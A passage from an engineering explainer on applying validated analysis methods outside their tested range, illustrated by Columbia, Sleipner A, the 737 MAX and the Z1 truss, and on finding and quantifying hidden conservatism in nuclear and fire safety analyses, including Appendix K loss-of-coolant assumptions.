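| Room width and length / ceiling height | 3.1 and 4.7 | 1.8 and 5.4 |

The control room's Q* is about a fifth above the tested range, and the room is squarer than the test room. McGrattan and Myers explain that room shape matters mainly for hand formulas and zone models, whose equations assume ordinary proportions. For a fluid-dynamics model such as FDS, only extreme shapes are a concern, so the discrepancy in Q* is the one that needs to be resolved.

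### Distance to the nearest test

If an engineer avoids the Q* problem by pooling all the experiments used to validate FDS, the pooled ranges can contain large regions with no tests. One series, in a chamber only 1 m high, reached a Q* of 58, and others, in aircraft hangars, had ceiling heights up to 59 times D*. A fire with a Q* of 20 under a ceiling at 40 times D* would therefore fall within both pooled ranges, although every enclosed test with a Q* above 7 had a ceiling height less than 6 times D*.

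It is safer to find the single series of experiments closest to the case, state where the case differs from it, and use that series' own errors. McGrattan and Myers call being in range necessary but not sufficient for validation. The groups help the engineer find the relevant experiments, but the engineer still has to check whether the model predicted them well enough.

### Changes of process and cliff edges

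Some boundaries matter more than others because the physics changes there. When φ passes 1, the air supply rather than the fuel begins to control the fire. When the flames reach the ceiling, they spread out beneath it. In its 2024 guide, ONR wanted a validation report to name the dominant processes, identify the changes that make the method inapplicable, and explain what stops users from applying a correlation outside its range. For example, the software could warn them.

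The formulas above show how close the control room is to each boundary. Flames would reach the ceiling only at about 3,400 kW, nearly five times the assumed power. But φ would reach 1 if the air supply fell from 1 m³ to 0.19 m³ per second, which could happen if the ventilation dampers closed. Even then, the fire would not run short of oxygen immediately, because the room holds about 570 kg of it. That would last almost three hours at full power if the fire could use all of it, though a real fire would weaken well before then.

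Engineers use sensitivity runs to look for cliff edges in a method's results. They vary one input at a time across its plausible range and somewhat beyond, then check whether the result changes steadily or jumps. ONR asked for runs that cover the approximations in the equations as well as the input data and boundary conditions, and wanted the runs to be chosen based on the weaknesses identified in the validation report.

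However, such runs can find only the cliff edges that the equations contain. The spreadsheet formula for the plume leaves out the hot layer, so it would predict a smooth rise in temperature as the fire grew, even while the real layer descended over the cable.

### When the case falls outside

The engineer can sometimes replace a case outside the tested range with a more severe one inside it. Widening the control-room fire to 0.7 m would lower Q* to 1.6, but it would also shorten the flames slightly, making the fire less severe in that respect. A fire of 850 kW and 0.8 m across releases more heat, has flames at least as tall and has a Q* of 1.3. Its other dimensionless groups are also within the tested range, except for the room's shape. If the cable survives this fire with an adequate allowance for the model's errors, the original fire needs no separate validation.

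A physical argument can justify a modest extrapolation if the same process dominates and the method's error doesn't drift near the edge of the tested range. Suppose the ratio of predicted to measured temperature rise stayed near 1.14 across all the tested values of Q*. Extrapolating from Q* = 1.9 to 2.3 would then be easy to defend. But if the ratio fell steadily from 1.2 to 1.0 over the range, the same trend would bring it to 0.95 at 2.3, where the method would underpredict the temperature rise.

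Extrapolating from tests is harder to justify for long accidents. ONR notes that a small experiment can rarely reproduce every important ratio of forces, because the dominant phenomena change from one phase of the accident to the next. If the engineer can neither bound the case nor justify the extrapolation, the method needs a new test before anyone relies on its result.

### Columbia

The Space Shuttle Columbia broke up during re-entry on 1 February 2003, killing its crew of seven. During launch, a piece of insulating foam had come off the external fuel tank and hit the left wing. While the shuttle was in orbit, engineers used an equation called Crater to estimate how deeply the foam had penetrated the heat-resistant tiles.

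The Columbia Accident Investigation Board traced Crater to a 1966 equation for micrometeoroid impacts, which engineers later adapted for tiles:

depth = 0.0195 (L/d)^0.45 d ρ^0.27 (V − V₀)^(2/3) / (S^(1/4) ρₜ^(1/6))

L, d and ρ are the length, diameter and density of the projectile. V is the component of its velocity into the tile, V₀ is the velocity needed to break the tile's coating, and S and ρₜ are the tile's strength and density. The Board compared the values for Columbia with the limits of the equation and of its tests.

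| Parameter | Tested or applicable range | Columbia analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Length / diameter | 1–20 | 3.3 |
| Foam density, lb per cubic foot | 1–3 | 2.4 |
| Velocity, feet per second | up to 810 | about 700 |
| Diameter, inches | 0.4–2.0 | 6 |
| Volume, cubic inches | up to 3 | 1,200 |

The first three values were comfortably in range, but the foam's volume, about 20 litres, was 400 times that of the largest test piece (or 640 times, by the larger of the team's two size estimates). The test pieces were about the size of a walnut, and nobody had tested larger debris because nobody believed it could hit the shuttle. The experimenters had also fired at single tiles, not at groups of tiles as installed.

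Crater predicted damage deeper than the tile was thick, which would have exposed the aluminium structure to the heat of re-entry. The engineers discounted this result for two reasons. First, Crater had over-predicted damage depth in tests with small pieces, so they regarded it as conservative. But the 20-litre block in this case was much larger, and according to the Board, Crater's precision outside its validated limits is unknown, so the engineers could not know whether it still over-predicted. Second, the equation ignored a dense, strong layer at the bottom of each tile. This reason had some physical basis, but the engineers had no measurement showing that the layer would stop a block of that size.

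The wing's leading edge, made of reinforced carbon-carbon, required a different algorithm, which engineers had calibrated in 1984 with ice cylinders less than an inch across. It predicted penetration at impact angles above 15 degrees, and in one of the team's scenarios the foam struck at 21 degrees. Because foam is less dense than ice, the team judged that it would not penetrate at that angle. Some engineers were uncomfortable with this judgment, but the team did no other analysis of the leading edge.

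After the accident, investigators ran impact tests on tiles and leading-edge panels at Southwest Research Institute (Southwest Research Institute, 2003). The Board concluded that the foam critically damaged the leading edge (findings reproduced by Spaceflight Now). The tests also showed that the panels resisted impacts much better than their specification required, but this hidden margin was not enough to save the shuttle.

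### Sleipner A

Sleipner A was a Norwegian gas platform whose concrete base had to withstand deep water during construction. On 23 August 1991, builders were lowering the base into a fjord when one of its walls failed, and the structure sank within 18 minutes. The total loss was about $700 million.

The designers had used a finite-element model, which divides a structure into small blocks, called elements, and calculates the forces between them. Oil & Gas Journal's *Statoil Cites Design Errors in Sleipner Structure Loss* (1991) reports the platform operator's finding that the model had 23,000 elements but calculated shear forces at the failed area that were only 53% of the correct values. Shear is the force that tends to slide one part of a wall past another. A summary accompanying an extract from the report by SINTEF, the investigation's technical adviser, gives the same error as a 47% underestimate.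 The mesh of elements was too coarse where the walls met in small triangular spaces called tricells.

A model with many elements can still be inaccurate at a single joint, so the description of its tested range should include mesh size. In *The Sleipner Incident* (2016), an exercise from the engineering simulation association NAFEMS, coarse meshes gave shear in the wrong direction on one side of the critical section when one common method was used to extract forces from the calculated stresses. Even with the finest mesh, the results varied by about 20% depending on where the engineer took the values.

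The correct shear can be calculated by hand because, by symmetry, each end of the wall carries half the water load. In the exercise's simplified geometry, that is 2.5 newtons per metre of height for each pascal of pressure, or about 1,600 kilonewtons per metre under 65 m of water. An engineer who had done this calculation would have known that something was wrong when the computer output showed about 850.

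The designers also overestimated the wall's strength. Collins, Vecchio and colleagues (2000), in *Failure of an Offshore Platform*, calculated that the wall would fail under 62 m of water, close to the estimated 65 m at which it did fail. The design code's formula gave 120 m, above the 105 m needed for a safety factor of 1.5. Collins and colleagues calculated the 62 m figure after the accident, for the firm responsible for the design, which weakens it as evidence. But the builder commissioned full-scale tests of eight sections, which confirmed the causes, according to Draugen Industriminne's *The Sleipner sinking and Draugen* (2018).

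Engineers designed the replacement with hand calculations, and they had most of it built before the new computer results arrived.

### Boeing 737 MAX

A method's tested range can include assumptions about people. On the 737 MAX, software called MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser to push the nose down when a sensor indicated that the wing was at too steep an angle to the airflow. In its safety assessment, Boeing assumed that pilots would readily recognise an unintended activation and counter it immediately.

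Boeing had pilots assess this hazard in a flight simulator. *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), by the US accident investigation agency NTSB, reports that the simulator moved the stabiliser as MCAS would have, turned the trim wheel and made the control column heavier. But Boeing did not simulate the sensor failure that could activate MCAS, so the pilots did not face the failure's other effects, which included a shaking control column and warnings that the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. Boeing classified the hazard as "major", two steps below "catastrophic", and this determined how rigorous the remaining safety work had to be.

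In October 2018 and March 2019, faulty sensor readings triggered MCAS on two flights, and 346 people died. On the first flight, the software pushed the nose down more than 20 times in six minutes while the crew kept correcting it. A different crew had faced the same fault on that aircraft's previous flight, but they eventually switched off the electric trim and landed safely.

None of the three crews responded as Boeing had assumed. The NTSB report shows that the simulator evidence covered a simpler situation than the one the pilots faced. It does not prove that a better simulator test would have prevented the crashes, because the NTSB was working from preliminary accident reports and acknowledged that other factors contributed. Boeing's assumptions were consistent with guidance from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator. The NTSB criticised that guidance for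 giving no clear direction on multiple alerts, and recommended that the FAA require better methods for validating the assumptions.

### The Z1 truss

Engineers can find the same problem before anyone is hurt. For early design work on the Z1 truss, a segment of the International Space Station, engineers modeled its bulkheads and panels as simple beams. This made the stress analysis fast and let them try many designs. They then used the same model to calculate the loads on the truss and to predict the result of its static test.

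NASA's *Limitations of extended use of simplified modeling* (1998) reports that the beam model's predictions for the truss correlated poorly with the measurements. Engineers rebuilt the critical parts of the model with more detailed elements, which improved the agreement but changed the calculated load paths. They therefore had to reassess the internal stresses after the hardware was finished, when a bad result could have meant costly modifications or restrictions on how astronauts used the truss. The beam model had been a reasonable design tool, but checking it against a more detailed model before manufacturing would have been much cheaper.

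### Warning signs

The clearest warning sign is a change of purpose. Before Columbia's last flight, engineers normally used Crater to judge whether small debris, usually ice, threatened the shuttle at launch, and they had never used it during a mission. The Z1 model was first used to compare designs and later to predict a test. A reviewer who asks what the method was last used for can spot such a change without understanding the equations.

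People can also overlook that a method is being used outside its tested range because it has a good reputation. The Sleipner designers trusted software from earlier platforms enough to specify outer walls 490 mm thick instead of 500 mm. Boeing used its assumptions about pilots across all its aircraft models. Past success supports using a method only in similar cases, and complying with guidance does not extend the tested range.

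Each case also had a check available that did not depend on the method. The Sleipner engineers could have calculated the shear by hand, and Boeing could have added the missing alerts to the simulation. Columbia's engineers asked for photographs of the wing in orbit because they knew that their calculations could not settle the matter. Managers declined to get the photographs, and the team never fully explained its assumptions and uncertainties to them. An engineer who reports a result from outside the tested range should list the tested values next to the new ones, such as a 2-inch limit next to a 6-inch projectile, so that whoever makes the decision can compare them.

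## Finding conservatism that was never recorded

A validated method can give a far too cautious answer even within its tested range, because analysts choose the inputs and assumptions for each case. To find the excess caution, engineers list the assumptions behind a result, compare the cautious calculation with a realistic one, and change the assumptions one at a time. They also ask the people who run the plant whether the answer looks right.

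The first signs of unrecorded conservatism often come from outside the calculation. According to the Safety Case Forum, an overly conservative safety case tends to be larger than expected and to list many more shortfalls than a similar or more hazardous facility has, and its owner tends not to find it credible. These signs can have other causes, so they justify a search but do not prove that the conservatism exists.

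### Listing the assumptions

For each assumption, the list should give the value used, the best estimate, the direction of the difference and the reason for it. In the Forum's standard example, the worker's dose has a cautious value of 60 mSv and a best estimate of 15 mSv. It might break down as follows (the assumptions and factors are illustrative).

| Assumption | Effect on dose | Direction | Reason |
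|---|---|---|---|
| Every container is as radioactive as the strongest | × 2.5 | Conservative | Convenience |
| The accident releases the highest fraction in the published range | × 2 | Conservative | Doubt |
| The worker takes 10 minutes to leave, not 5 | × 2 | Conservative | Convenience |
| The release mixes evenly through the room | × 0.4 | Optimistic | Convenience |

The four factors multiply to 4, the ratio of 60 to 15. The last factor is an optimism, because the worker stands close to the release, where the air is more contaminated than the room's average. An analyst who removed the three conservatisms but missed this optimism would report 6 mSv, less than half the best estimate.

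That mistake is easy to make because people usually start searching when a result has failed. The Forum recommends an intensive search for excess conservatism when a dose is just above a threshold, for example 20–40 mSv against a threshold of 20 mSv. This is sensible, but it also gives the analyst a reason to stop as soon as the result passes. Completing the list before changing anything is a simple way to guard against this.

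DNFSB (2002), a letter to the US energy secretary from the board that oversees safety at US defence nuclear facilities, describes what happens without such protection. The board had encouraged the Department of Energy to reduce unrealistic conservatism, for instance by recognising that equipment has physical limits or that two assumed conditions could not occur together. Its staff then found analyses whose inputs were no longer bounding. Some also took credit for operators' actions, or for equipment not qualified for the purpose, in calculations meant to show the consequences without any protection. The board was concerned that the wish to save money had contributed.

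#### Assumptions inherited from other people

Some of the most important assumptions may be in results the analyst received from someone else. In one of the Forum's cases, a store held radioactive packages that generated heat and needed a fan to cool them. Safety analysts asked specialists whether the packages would release radioactivity if the fan failed. Four weeks later, the specialists answered that they could not prove a release was impossible, and the analysts assumed that one could happen.

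After several more weeks, the analysts found that the store would need an extra fan with its own electricity supply and backup generator. It would also need restrictions on fan maintenance and an emergency instruction that staff practised every year. Even then, the calculated risk would be uncomfortably high.

The analysts went back to the specialists only at this point. They learned that the thermal calculation had included natural ventilation but not heat conduction. It had also assumed that the temperature would rise to equilibrium without anyone restoring the cooling, and nobody had worked out in detail how hot the packages had to be to release anything. When the specialists did the analysis properly, they found that no release could reasonably occur.

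The analysts had taken "we cannot prove it is safe" to mean "it may fail", which was a cautious assumption. If they had listed it as one, someone could have asked how much work the specialists had done to reach their answer. The Forum adds that if the consequences of a release had been minor, the analysts could have kept the assumption, identified it as a potential conservatism and saved the specialists' time.

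#### Conservatism that has to stay

Some entries on the list cannot be removed with the data available. The Forum describes a store of old waste drums with little documentation. A sample from one leaking drum contained uranium and no plutonium. But a monitor had given significant plutonium readings for all the drums, including that one, possibly because uranium interferes with the measurement. A gram of plutonium is as harmful inside the body as about a million grams of uranium. The Forum considers it reasonable to assume uranium for the sampled drum but plutonium for all the others, even though this makes the safety case harder. Resolving the doubt would require sampling more drums.

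#### Optimism on the same list

The search can also show that a supposedly cautious analysis is unsafe. NRC's *Deficiencies in the Documentation of Design Basis Radiological Analyses* (2001) gives an example from reactor accident calculations. Older guidance let analysts assume that half of the iodine released from the core sticks to surfaces immediately. Later guidance let them calculate this process in more detail. Either approach was acceptable alone, but an analyst who used both in one calculation would count the same removal twice.

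The second example is the leakage of outside air into a reactor's control room during an accident, which affects the operators' radiation dose. A fifth of US power reactors had measured this leakage with a tracer gas, and every test found more than the safety analysis had assumed. The analysts otherwise followed rules intended to be conservative, and only a measurement could show that this input was not conservative.

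### Running a best estimate alongside

Comparing a result with a best estimate shows all the caution in the result only if the best estimate contains none of its own. One UK nuclear operator routinely calculated a worst-case and a best-estimate dose for each accident. The Forum reports that, for radioactivity taken into the body, the worst-case dose was around 200 times the best estimate. When the operator reviewed the best estimate, it found many conservatisms there too, and concluded that the lower dose was already appropriately conservative. The worst-case calculation therefore overstated the dose by a factor of more than 200, but the operator had still not measured how much more.

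Such gaps occur at more than one operator. In *Understanding and Effectively Managing Conservatisms in Safety Analysis of Nonreactor Nuclear Facilities*, Modarres, Krahn and O’Brien (2021) compared conservative and best-estimate results in two case studies and found excess margins that could reach a factor of ten or more.

The Forum's figure shows why a best estimate needs its own list of assumptions. Analysts often build one by relaxing the inputs they remember choosing and leaving standard values unchanged. For example, the Forum says that analysts usually set the fraction released to the air conservatively, but generally nobody knows by how much.

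### Changing one assumption at a time

After the best estimate has shown the total conservatism, changing one assumption at a time shows where it comes from. In the worker example, using realistic container contents alone lowers the dose from 60 to 24 mSv, and correcting the release fraction alone lowers it from 60 to 30 mSv. Correcting only the mixing assumption raises the dose to 150 mSv, which would exceed an acceptance limit of 100 mSv.

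Saunders and Burns (2014), in *Characterizing Fire PRA Quantitative Models*, did this for the fire risk models of three US nuclear plants. The models followed a method that the NRC and EPRI had agreed was bounding. They estimated the core damage frequency, the expected number of fires per year that would damage the reactor core. The table shows how much this frequency fell when Saunders and Burns relaxed each assumption separately.

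| Relaxed assumption | Plant 1 | Plant 2 | Plant 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| How often fires start | 21% | 25% | 21% |
| Control of temporary combustible material | 3% | 11% | 7% |
| Probability and duration of circuit faults | 41% | 22% | 30% |
| One treatment for all electrical cabinets | 65% | 8% | 12% |
| Fires keep growing despite firefighting | 64% | 1% | 4% |
| Power of cabinet fires | 69% | 72% | 34% |
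| Operators' errors during fires | 46% | 13% | 13% |
| Every fire forces a reactor shutdown | 21% | 4% | 13% |
| Operators have to leave the control room | 10% | 0% | 2% |
| Nobody restores outside power | 10% | 18% | 1% |

The effect of a conservative assumption can vary widely between plants. Allowing for firefighting reduced the calculated risk by nearly two-thirds at Plant 1 but by only 1% at Plant 2, so engineers cannot rely on a search for hidden conservatism done at a similar site.

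The effects also overlap. A smaller fire and faster firefighting may both save the same cable, but that benefit counts only once. Plant 1's reductions add up to 350%, which is impossible, and multiplying what remains after each one would suggest a combined reduction of about a factor of 160. When Saunders and Burns relaxed all the assumptions together, the largest reduction at any plant was about a factor of ten.

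Overlap can also hide a conservatism if the analyst starts from the best estimate. Suppose a cable burns only if the fire is strong and the firefighters are slow. Adding either pessimistic assumption alone to the best estimate doesn't change the result, so each looks harmless, but adding both makes the analysis predict that the cable burns. Analysts should therefore relax pessimistic assumptions in the cautious case and also add them to the best estimate, and should test pairs of assumptions that affect the same failure.

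These reductions show how much the assumptions could affect the results, not how much conservatism the models contained. To test the assumption about the fire's power, for example, Saunders and Burns used a cabinet fire too small to damage the target cables. They also worked for the engineering firm that had developed the alternative treatment of cabinets, which the NRC had declined to endorse. The original method was not conservative throughout. It halved the probability of certain faults in circuits with a particular kind of transformer, a reduction that later tests by the NRC and EPRI did not support.

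### Asking the people who run the plant

Operators can often recognise a wrong answer without knowing how the analysts got it. The radiation on the ramp was too weak to trip the new interlock, and a dose-rate measurement during an earlier fuel movement would have revealed the error before anyone bought the equipment.

What people do at a plant can be as informative as what they say. At an old building described by the Forum, engineers could not confirm that the roof would stay up if the ventilation system drew out too much air. Yet nobody had limited how many people could work on the roof. Either the workers were in danger or the engineers did not really believe their own conclusion. The building was known to leak, which would have kept the pressure difference small, and the Forum judged the conclusion over-conservative.

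Operators can also correct assumptions about staffing. A common formula for a worker's yearly risk of death multiplies each accident's frequency by its dose and by 0.05 deaths per sievert, then adds up the results. It assumes that the same worker is present for every accident and always receives the highest dose. Covering one post around the clock typically takes five people, so for shift workers the first assumption alone overstates the risk by a factor of about five. The Forum suggests that reducing the estimate by a total factor of ten may sometimes be appropriate, but wants a justification for each case.

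Operators make mistakes in the other direction too. The Forum warns that they sometimes call an event impossible when it is only very rare, or when only the safety equipment under assessment prevents it. An operator's doubts are a good reason to check a calculation, but an analyst still needs data to change it.

### How conservatisms multiply

Large excesses such as the factor of 200 can arise without any single extreme assumption. Suppose a dose is the product of *n* independent quantities, such as the amount of material, the fraction released and the fraction that passes a filter. Each follows a log-normal distribution (its logarithm follows a bell curve) with a 95th percentile 10 times its median.

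An analyst who sets each of *n* quantities to its 95th percentile, 10 times its median, calculates a dose 10ⁿ times the median dose. But the quantities will rarely all be high at once. Multiplying them adds their logarithms, and the standard deviation of a sum of *n* similar independent terms grows only with the square root of *n*. The true 95th percentile of the dose is therefore 10^√n times the median. For three quantities, the analyst's value is 1,000 times the median, while the true value is about 54 times the median.

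The analyst meant to leave a 5% chance of a higher dose but left about 0.2%. For quantities of equal spread, this percentage depends only on how many are multiplied. The product of two 95th percentiles is always a 99th percentile, and the product of three is about a 99.8th. *Understanding Relative Risk* (El-Shanawany, 2014) gives an example with two safety systems that must both fail. The product of their 95th-percentile failure probabilities was 1.4 × 10⁻⁵, whereas the true 95th percentile of the product was 3.7 × 10⁻⁶.

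The argument predates its use in nuclear safety cases. *The magnitude of compounding conservatisms in Superfund risk assessments* applied it to contaminated land in the US, where the methods that the environmental regulator prescribed distorted the regulator's own risk targets. Bogen (1994), in *A Note on Compounded Conservatism*, derived the effect for products of log-normal inputs and also called it "creeping safety".

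The Safety Case Forum took it from a technical bulletin that Kamiar Jamali wrote in 2014 for the National Nuclear Security Administration, the US agency responsible for nuclear weapons. Jamali repeated the case in a journal article, *Achieving reasonable conservatism in nuclear safety analyses* (2015). He argued that caution becomes extreme faster than experts expect, and proposed the mean as the standard value for an uncertain input.

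According to the Forum, Jamali's bulletin recommended bounding values for one or two inputs and means for nearly all the rest. Because some dose calculations have only a few inputs, the Forum changed this to bounding values for typically two inputs, set at about their 95th percentiles. The table shows results for both versions. The first column gives the ratio of each input's 95th percentile to its median, and all other values are multiples of the median result.

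| Inputs | All at 95th percentile | True 95th percentile | Two at 95th, rest at mean | One at 95th, rest at mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three, ratio 10 | 1,000 | 54 | 266 | 71 |
| Three, ratio 3 | 27 | 6.7 | 11 | 4.7 |
| Ten, ratio 1.5 | 58 | 3.6 | 2.9 | 2.0 |

With three inputs, the Forum's rule stays above the true 95th percentile, but it is about five times too high when the inputs are very uncertain, because the mean of such an input is 2.7 times the median. Using only one high value comes closer in the first row but falls below the true 95th percentile in the second. With ten fairly well-known inputs, even the Forum's rule underestimates the 95th percentile.

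The choice of which two inputs to set high also matters. If one input has a ratio of 10 and two have a ratio of 1.5, the true 95th percentile is 10.7 times the median. Setting the two well-known inputs high and the very uncertain one to its mean gives only 6.0 times the median. An analyst using the rule should set the most uncertain inputs to their 95th percentiles and, if there are more than four or five inputs, check the answer with a proper statistical calculation.

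This arithmetic fails if the inputs rise together. A hotter fire, for example, may release more material from a container and also damage the filter. If three inputs moved in perfect step, the true 95th percentile would be 1,000 times the median, and the stacked worst case would be right. The analyst has to show that the inputs are independent before calling a result absurdly conservative.

### Margin against earthquakes

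Multiplication also produces hidden margin in structures. Engineers estimate how strong an earthquake a building can survive by multiplying the strength of the earthquake it was designed for by separate factors for the caution in the design. As an illustrative example, a wall might be designed for a peak ground acceleration of 0.2 g, or a fifth of the acceleration due to gravity.

- **Strength.** The wall can carry 300 units of load. It always carries 60, and the design earthquake adds 120. The earthquake load could therefore grow by a factor of (300 − 60) / 120 = 2.0 before the wall reached its strength.
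- **Energy absorption.** Steel and reinforced concrete can deform permanently without collapsing, and absorb energy as they do. If the design ignored this, it might be worth a factor of 1.5.
- **Response.** The design calculation may have exaggerated how much the building amplifies the ground's motion, for instance by assuming too little damping. Correcting this might give a factor of 1.4.

The product is 4.2, so the wall's median capacity is 0.84 g, meaning it has an even chance of surviving that acceleration. The full factor of 4.2 is therefore not a safe margin. If the logarithm of the wall's capacity has a standard deviation of 0.4, the chance of failure reaches 5% at about 0.44 g, or 2.2 times the design value.

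Real earthquakes have tested such margins. Shaking went well beyond the design basis at the Kashiwazaki-Kariwa nuclear plant in Japan in July 2007 and at the North Anna plant in Virginia in August 2011. The operating reactors at both plants shut down safely, and inspectors found no serious damage to safety equipment, although a transformer caught fire at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa.

Survival gives only a lower bound on the margin. If the wall above withstood 0.4 g, engineers would know that its three factors multiplied to at least 2 for that motion. They would not know which factor had provided the margin, or whether the wall would withstand a longer earthquake with the same peak. The two earthquakes also suggested that the designers had underestimated the hazard. Conservatism in the structural design made up for this, so an engineer who removed it without reviewing the hazard estimate could have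 left the plant unsafe.

The Forum considers it over-conservative to assume that a building will collapse in any earthquake larger than the one it was designed for, because damage usually increases gradually. It wants anyone who relies on this gradual increase to provide evidence for it. A sea wall has no comparable margin, because a tsunami only slightly higher than the wall could be catastrophic.

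### When conservatism becomes optimism

An assumption is conservative only with respect to a particular question. The NRC gives an example in which one analysis uses both the lowest and highest values of the same input. After a reactor accident, water sprays wash radioactive iodine out of the air in the containment building. The lowest spray flow is the cautious assumption for calculating how much iodine they remove. The water then collects in a sump, where too low a pH would let iodine escape back into the air. The highest flow may be the cautious assumption for calculating the lowest pH.

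According to the Forum, the designers of a tank for self-heating radioactive liquid provided four cooling coils, enough for the hottest liquid they expected, but gave little or no thought to overcooling. In operation, the liquid became too cold, so staff took two coils out of use. A later safety review found that an unused coil could leak and fill with radioactive liquid, which would then flow out past the shielding when someone reopened the coil. This never happened, but the hazard existed only because of the extra cooling capacity.

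#### Equipment out of service

The same reversal affects decisions about maintenance. A plant may allow equipment to be out of service only until the added risk uses up a fixed budget:

allowed time = risk budget / (risk with the equipment out − normal risk)

Suppose the budget is a 1 in a million (10⁻⁶) chance of core damage, and the risk is 1.1 × 10⁻⁴ a year with a pump out of service and 10⁻⁵ a year normally. The difference is 10⁻⁴ a year, so the pump may be out for 0.01 years, or 3.7 days. If a cautious analyst has overstated the normal risk as 5 × 10⁻⁵ a year, the difference shrinks to 6 × 10⁻⁵ and the allowed time rises to 6.1 days. The plant would then take on about 1.7 times the budgeted risk.

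This happens when the conservatism is in the reliability of the pump itself. Exaggerating the pump's chance of failure raises the normal risk but not the risk with the pump out of service, when it is certain not to work. A conservatism that adds the same amount to both risks cancels out, while one that exaggerates the backup pump's failure rate widens the difference and shortens the allowed time. The analyst therefore has to know which equipment a conservatism affects before calling it safe. Saunders and Burns warn that conservative fire models may mask changes in risk in such evaluations, though they did not test this.

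El-Shanawany describes a related effect on relative risk. In his example, an accident requires two independent safety systems to fail, each with a best-estimate failure probability of 1 in 1,000. The conservative analysis uses 1 in 100.

| | Conservative | Best estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Both systems available | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| One system out for maintenance | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 |
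| Increase during maintenance | 100 times | 1,000 times |
| Share of yearly risk from 12 hours of maintenance | 12% | 58% |

The increase equals one divided by the failure probability of the system that staff remove, so overstating that probability tenfold understates the increase tenfold. A manager who saw the 12% might reasonably spend money elsewhere, although more than half of the real risk occurs during half a day each year.

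However, the conservative analysis still overstates the risk itself, both in normal operation and during maintenance. Under a fixed budget like the one above, it would allow only about a tenth of the correct maintenance time. El-Shanawany's effect is therefore inconvenient when managers use an absolute budget, but dangerous when they set priorities using ratios or shares.

#### Priorities

Uneven conservatism can distort a ranking of risks. In one of the plants Saunders and Burns studied, a fire in temporary combustible material accounted for about 5% of the fire risk under the original assumptions and about 40% after they relaxed all of them. An operator who trusted the first ranking would have spent most of the money on other fires. *Perils of Prudence* similarly argues that exaggerated estimates can lead governments to regulate small risks strictly while larger ones continue, possibly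 causing more harm overall.

El-Shanawany adds that caution about known accidents can make analysts complacent about accidents they have left out. He counts at least three severe reactor accidents in about 15,000 reactor-years, or about one per 5,000 reactor-years, and sees this as a strong indication that risk models may be missing important contributors. He acknowledges that the comparison is crude, since reactor designs and sites differ. Exaggerating the accidents in a model does not make up for leaving others out, because operators still would not know to guard against the missing ones.

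He concludes that analysts should always replace conservative values with best estimates and explicit uncertainties. Where that full reanalysis would take too much work, analysts can at least record whether an assumption is cautious or optimistic for each use. The entry for the spray would read "low flow: cautious for iodine removal, optimistic for sump pH", and the next person to use the number would know to check both.

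## Replacing stacked worst cases with quantified uncertainty

Replacing every cautious value in an analysis with a best estimate and an explicit uncertainty is a large job. US engineers have done it for the emergency cooling of reactor cores, where the main obstacle was a set of assumptions written into the regulations.

### The conservatisms of Appendix K

In a loss-of-coolant accident, a pipe breaks and the reactor loses the water that cools its fuel. The chain reaction stops, but radioactivity in the fuel keeps producing decay heat. During the first phase, blowdown, water rushes out of the break and the cladding (the metal tubes around the fuel) heats up. Emergency systems then refill the vessel and cover the fuel again, a phase called reflood. Cladding that gets too hot reacts with steam, turns brittle and may shatter.

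In January 1974, US regulators set acceptance limits for this accident. The two that matter most here are a peak cladding temperature of 2,200 °F (1,204 °C) and oxidation of no more than 17% of the cladding's thickness. Appendix K to the same regulations prescribed how to calculate them. Among other things, analysts had to assume that:

- the reactor had been running at 102% of its licensed power
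- decay heat was 20% above the industry standard of the time
- hot cladding reacted with steam at the rate given by the Baker-Just formula, which is too fast at high temperatures
- emergency water injected while steam could still sweep it out of the break was lost
- only steam cooled the fuel while the water level rose by less than an inch per second
- the most damaging single failure of emergency equipment occurred.

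In 1974, regulators had little choice but to rely on conservative assumptions. As NRC explained in *Emergency Core Cooling System Evaluation Models* (2000), there were too few experiments to show how much each input affected the result. Anyone could read the assumptions, but the conservatism in them was still hidden because, as Kessler and Fader (1977) noted, nobody had quantified it.

### What the assumptions were worth

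The temperatures below are in °F, like the US limits. A difference of 100 °F is 56 °C.

Kessler and Fader kept the licensing computer programs for one reactor design but made selected inputs and models realistic. The calculated peak cladding temperature fell by 980 °F. The licensing analysis had set the highest permitted local power in the core at the level where the calculated peak just reached 2,200 °F, so its conservatism limited how the reactor could operate.

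In a paper in NRC's *Twelfth Water Reactor Safety Research Information Meeting* (1985), Rohatgi, Yuelys-Miksis and Saha of Brookhaven National Laboratory separated some of the sources of conservatism. They ran TRAC, a realistic code, three times for a Westinghouse reactor and compared the results with Westinghouse's licensing calculation.

| Calculation | Peak temperature | Increase over the row above |
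|---|---|---|
| TRAC, realistic conditions | 980 °F | |
| TRAC, licensing conditions, coolant pumps free to turn | 1,470 °F | 490 °F |
| TRAC, licensing conditions, pump rotors locked | 1,616 °F | 146 °F |
| Westinghouse licensing calculation | 2,176 °F | 560 °F |

The licensing calculation left a margin of 24 °F to the limit, while the realistic one left 1,220 °F. The last increase in margin is the least certain, because it comes from comparing two different codes and so includes the errors of both. The realistic result of 980 °F is also a best estimate with no allowance for uncertainty, so not all of the 1,220 °F was usable margin.

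*Quantifying Reactor Safety Margins* (Boyack, Duffey and colleagues, 1988) describes an earlier study that removed five Appendix K assumptions one after another. The assumptions concerned the steam reaction, decay heat, the lost emergency water and two aspects of how water separates from steam above the core. Together they had added about 700 °F to the reflood peak. The amount attributed to each assumption depends on the order of removal because their effects overlap, as they did in the fire risk models.

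Assuming 102% power added far less to the peak temperature. NRC estimates that the peak changes by about 15 °F for each 1% of power, so the extra 2% added about 30 °F.

Removing the five assumptions hardly changed the blowdown peak. This matters because an accident can have several temperature peaks, and reducing the highest one lowers the maximum temperature only until another peak becomes the highest. P. D. Wheatley of the Idaho National Engineering Laboratory found this in a boiling water reactor, in another paper from the NRC meeting. In licensing calculations, the highest peak occurred during reflood, but with a realistic code, the blowdown peak was 31 °F higher than the reflood peak. Wheatley considered this difference smaller than the uncertainty of the analysis.

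Some of the conservatism came from older computer codes rather than from the regulations. *Development and Assessment of the Appendix K Version of RELAP5-3D* (Liang, Chang and Hung, 2002) reports that when Westinghouse reanalyzed Taiwan's Maanshan plant with a newer code that still followed Appendix K, the calculated peak cladding temperature fell from 2,170 °F to 1,725 °F. An operator who has already switched to such a code has removed part of the conservatism that the older studies measured, and cannot count that part again.

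### The 1988 rule

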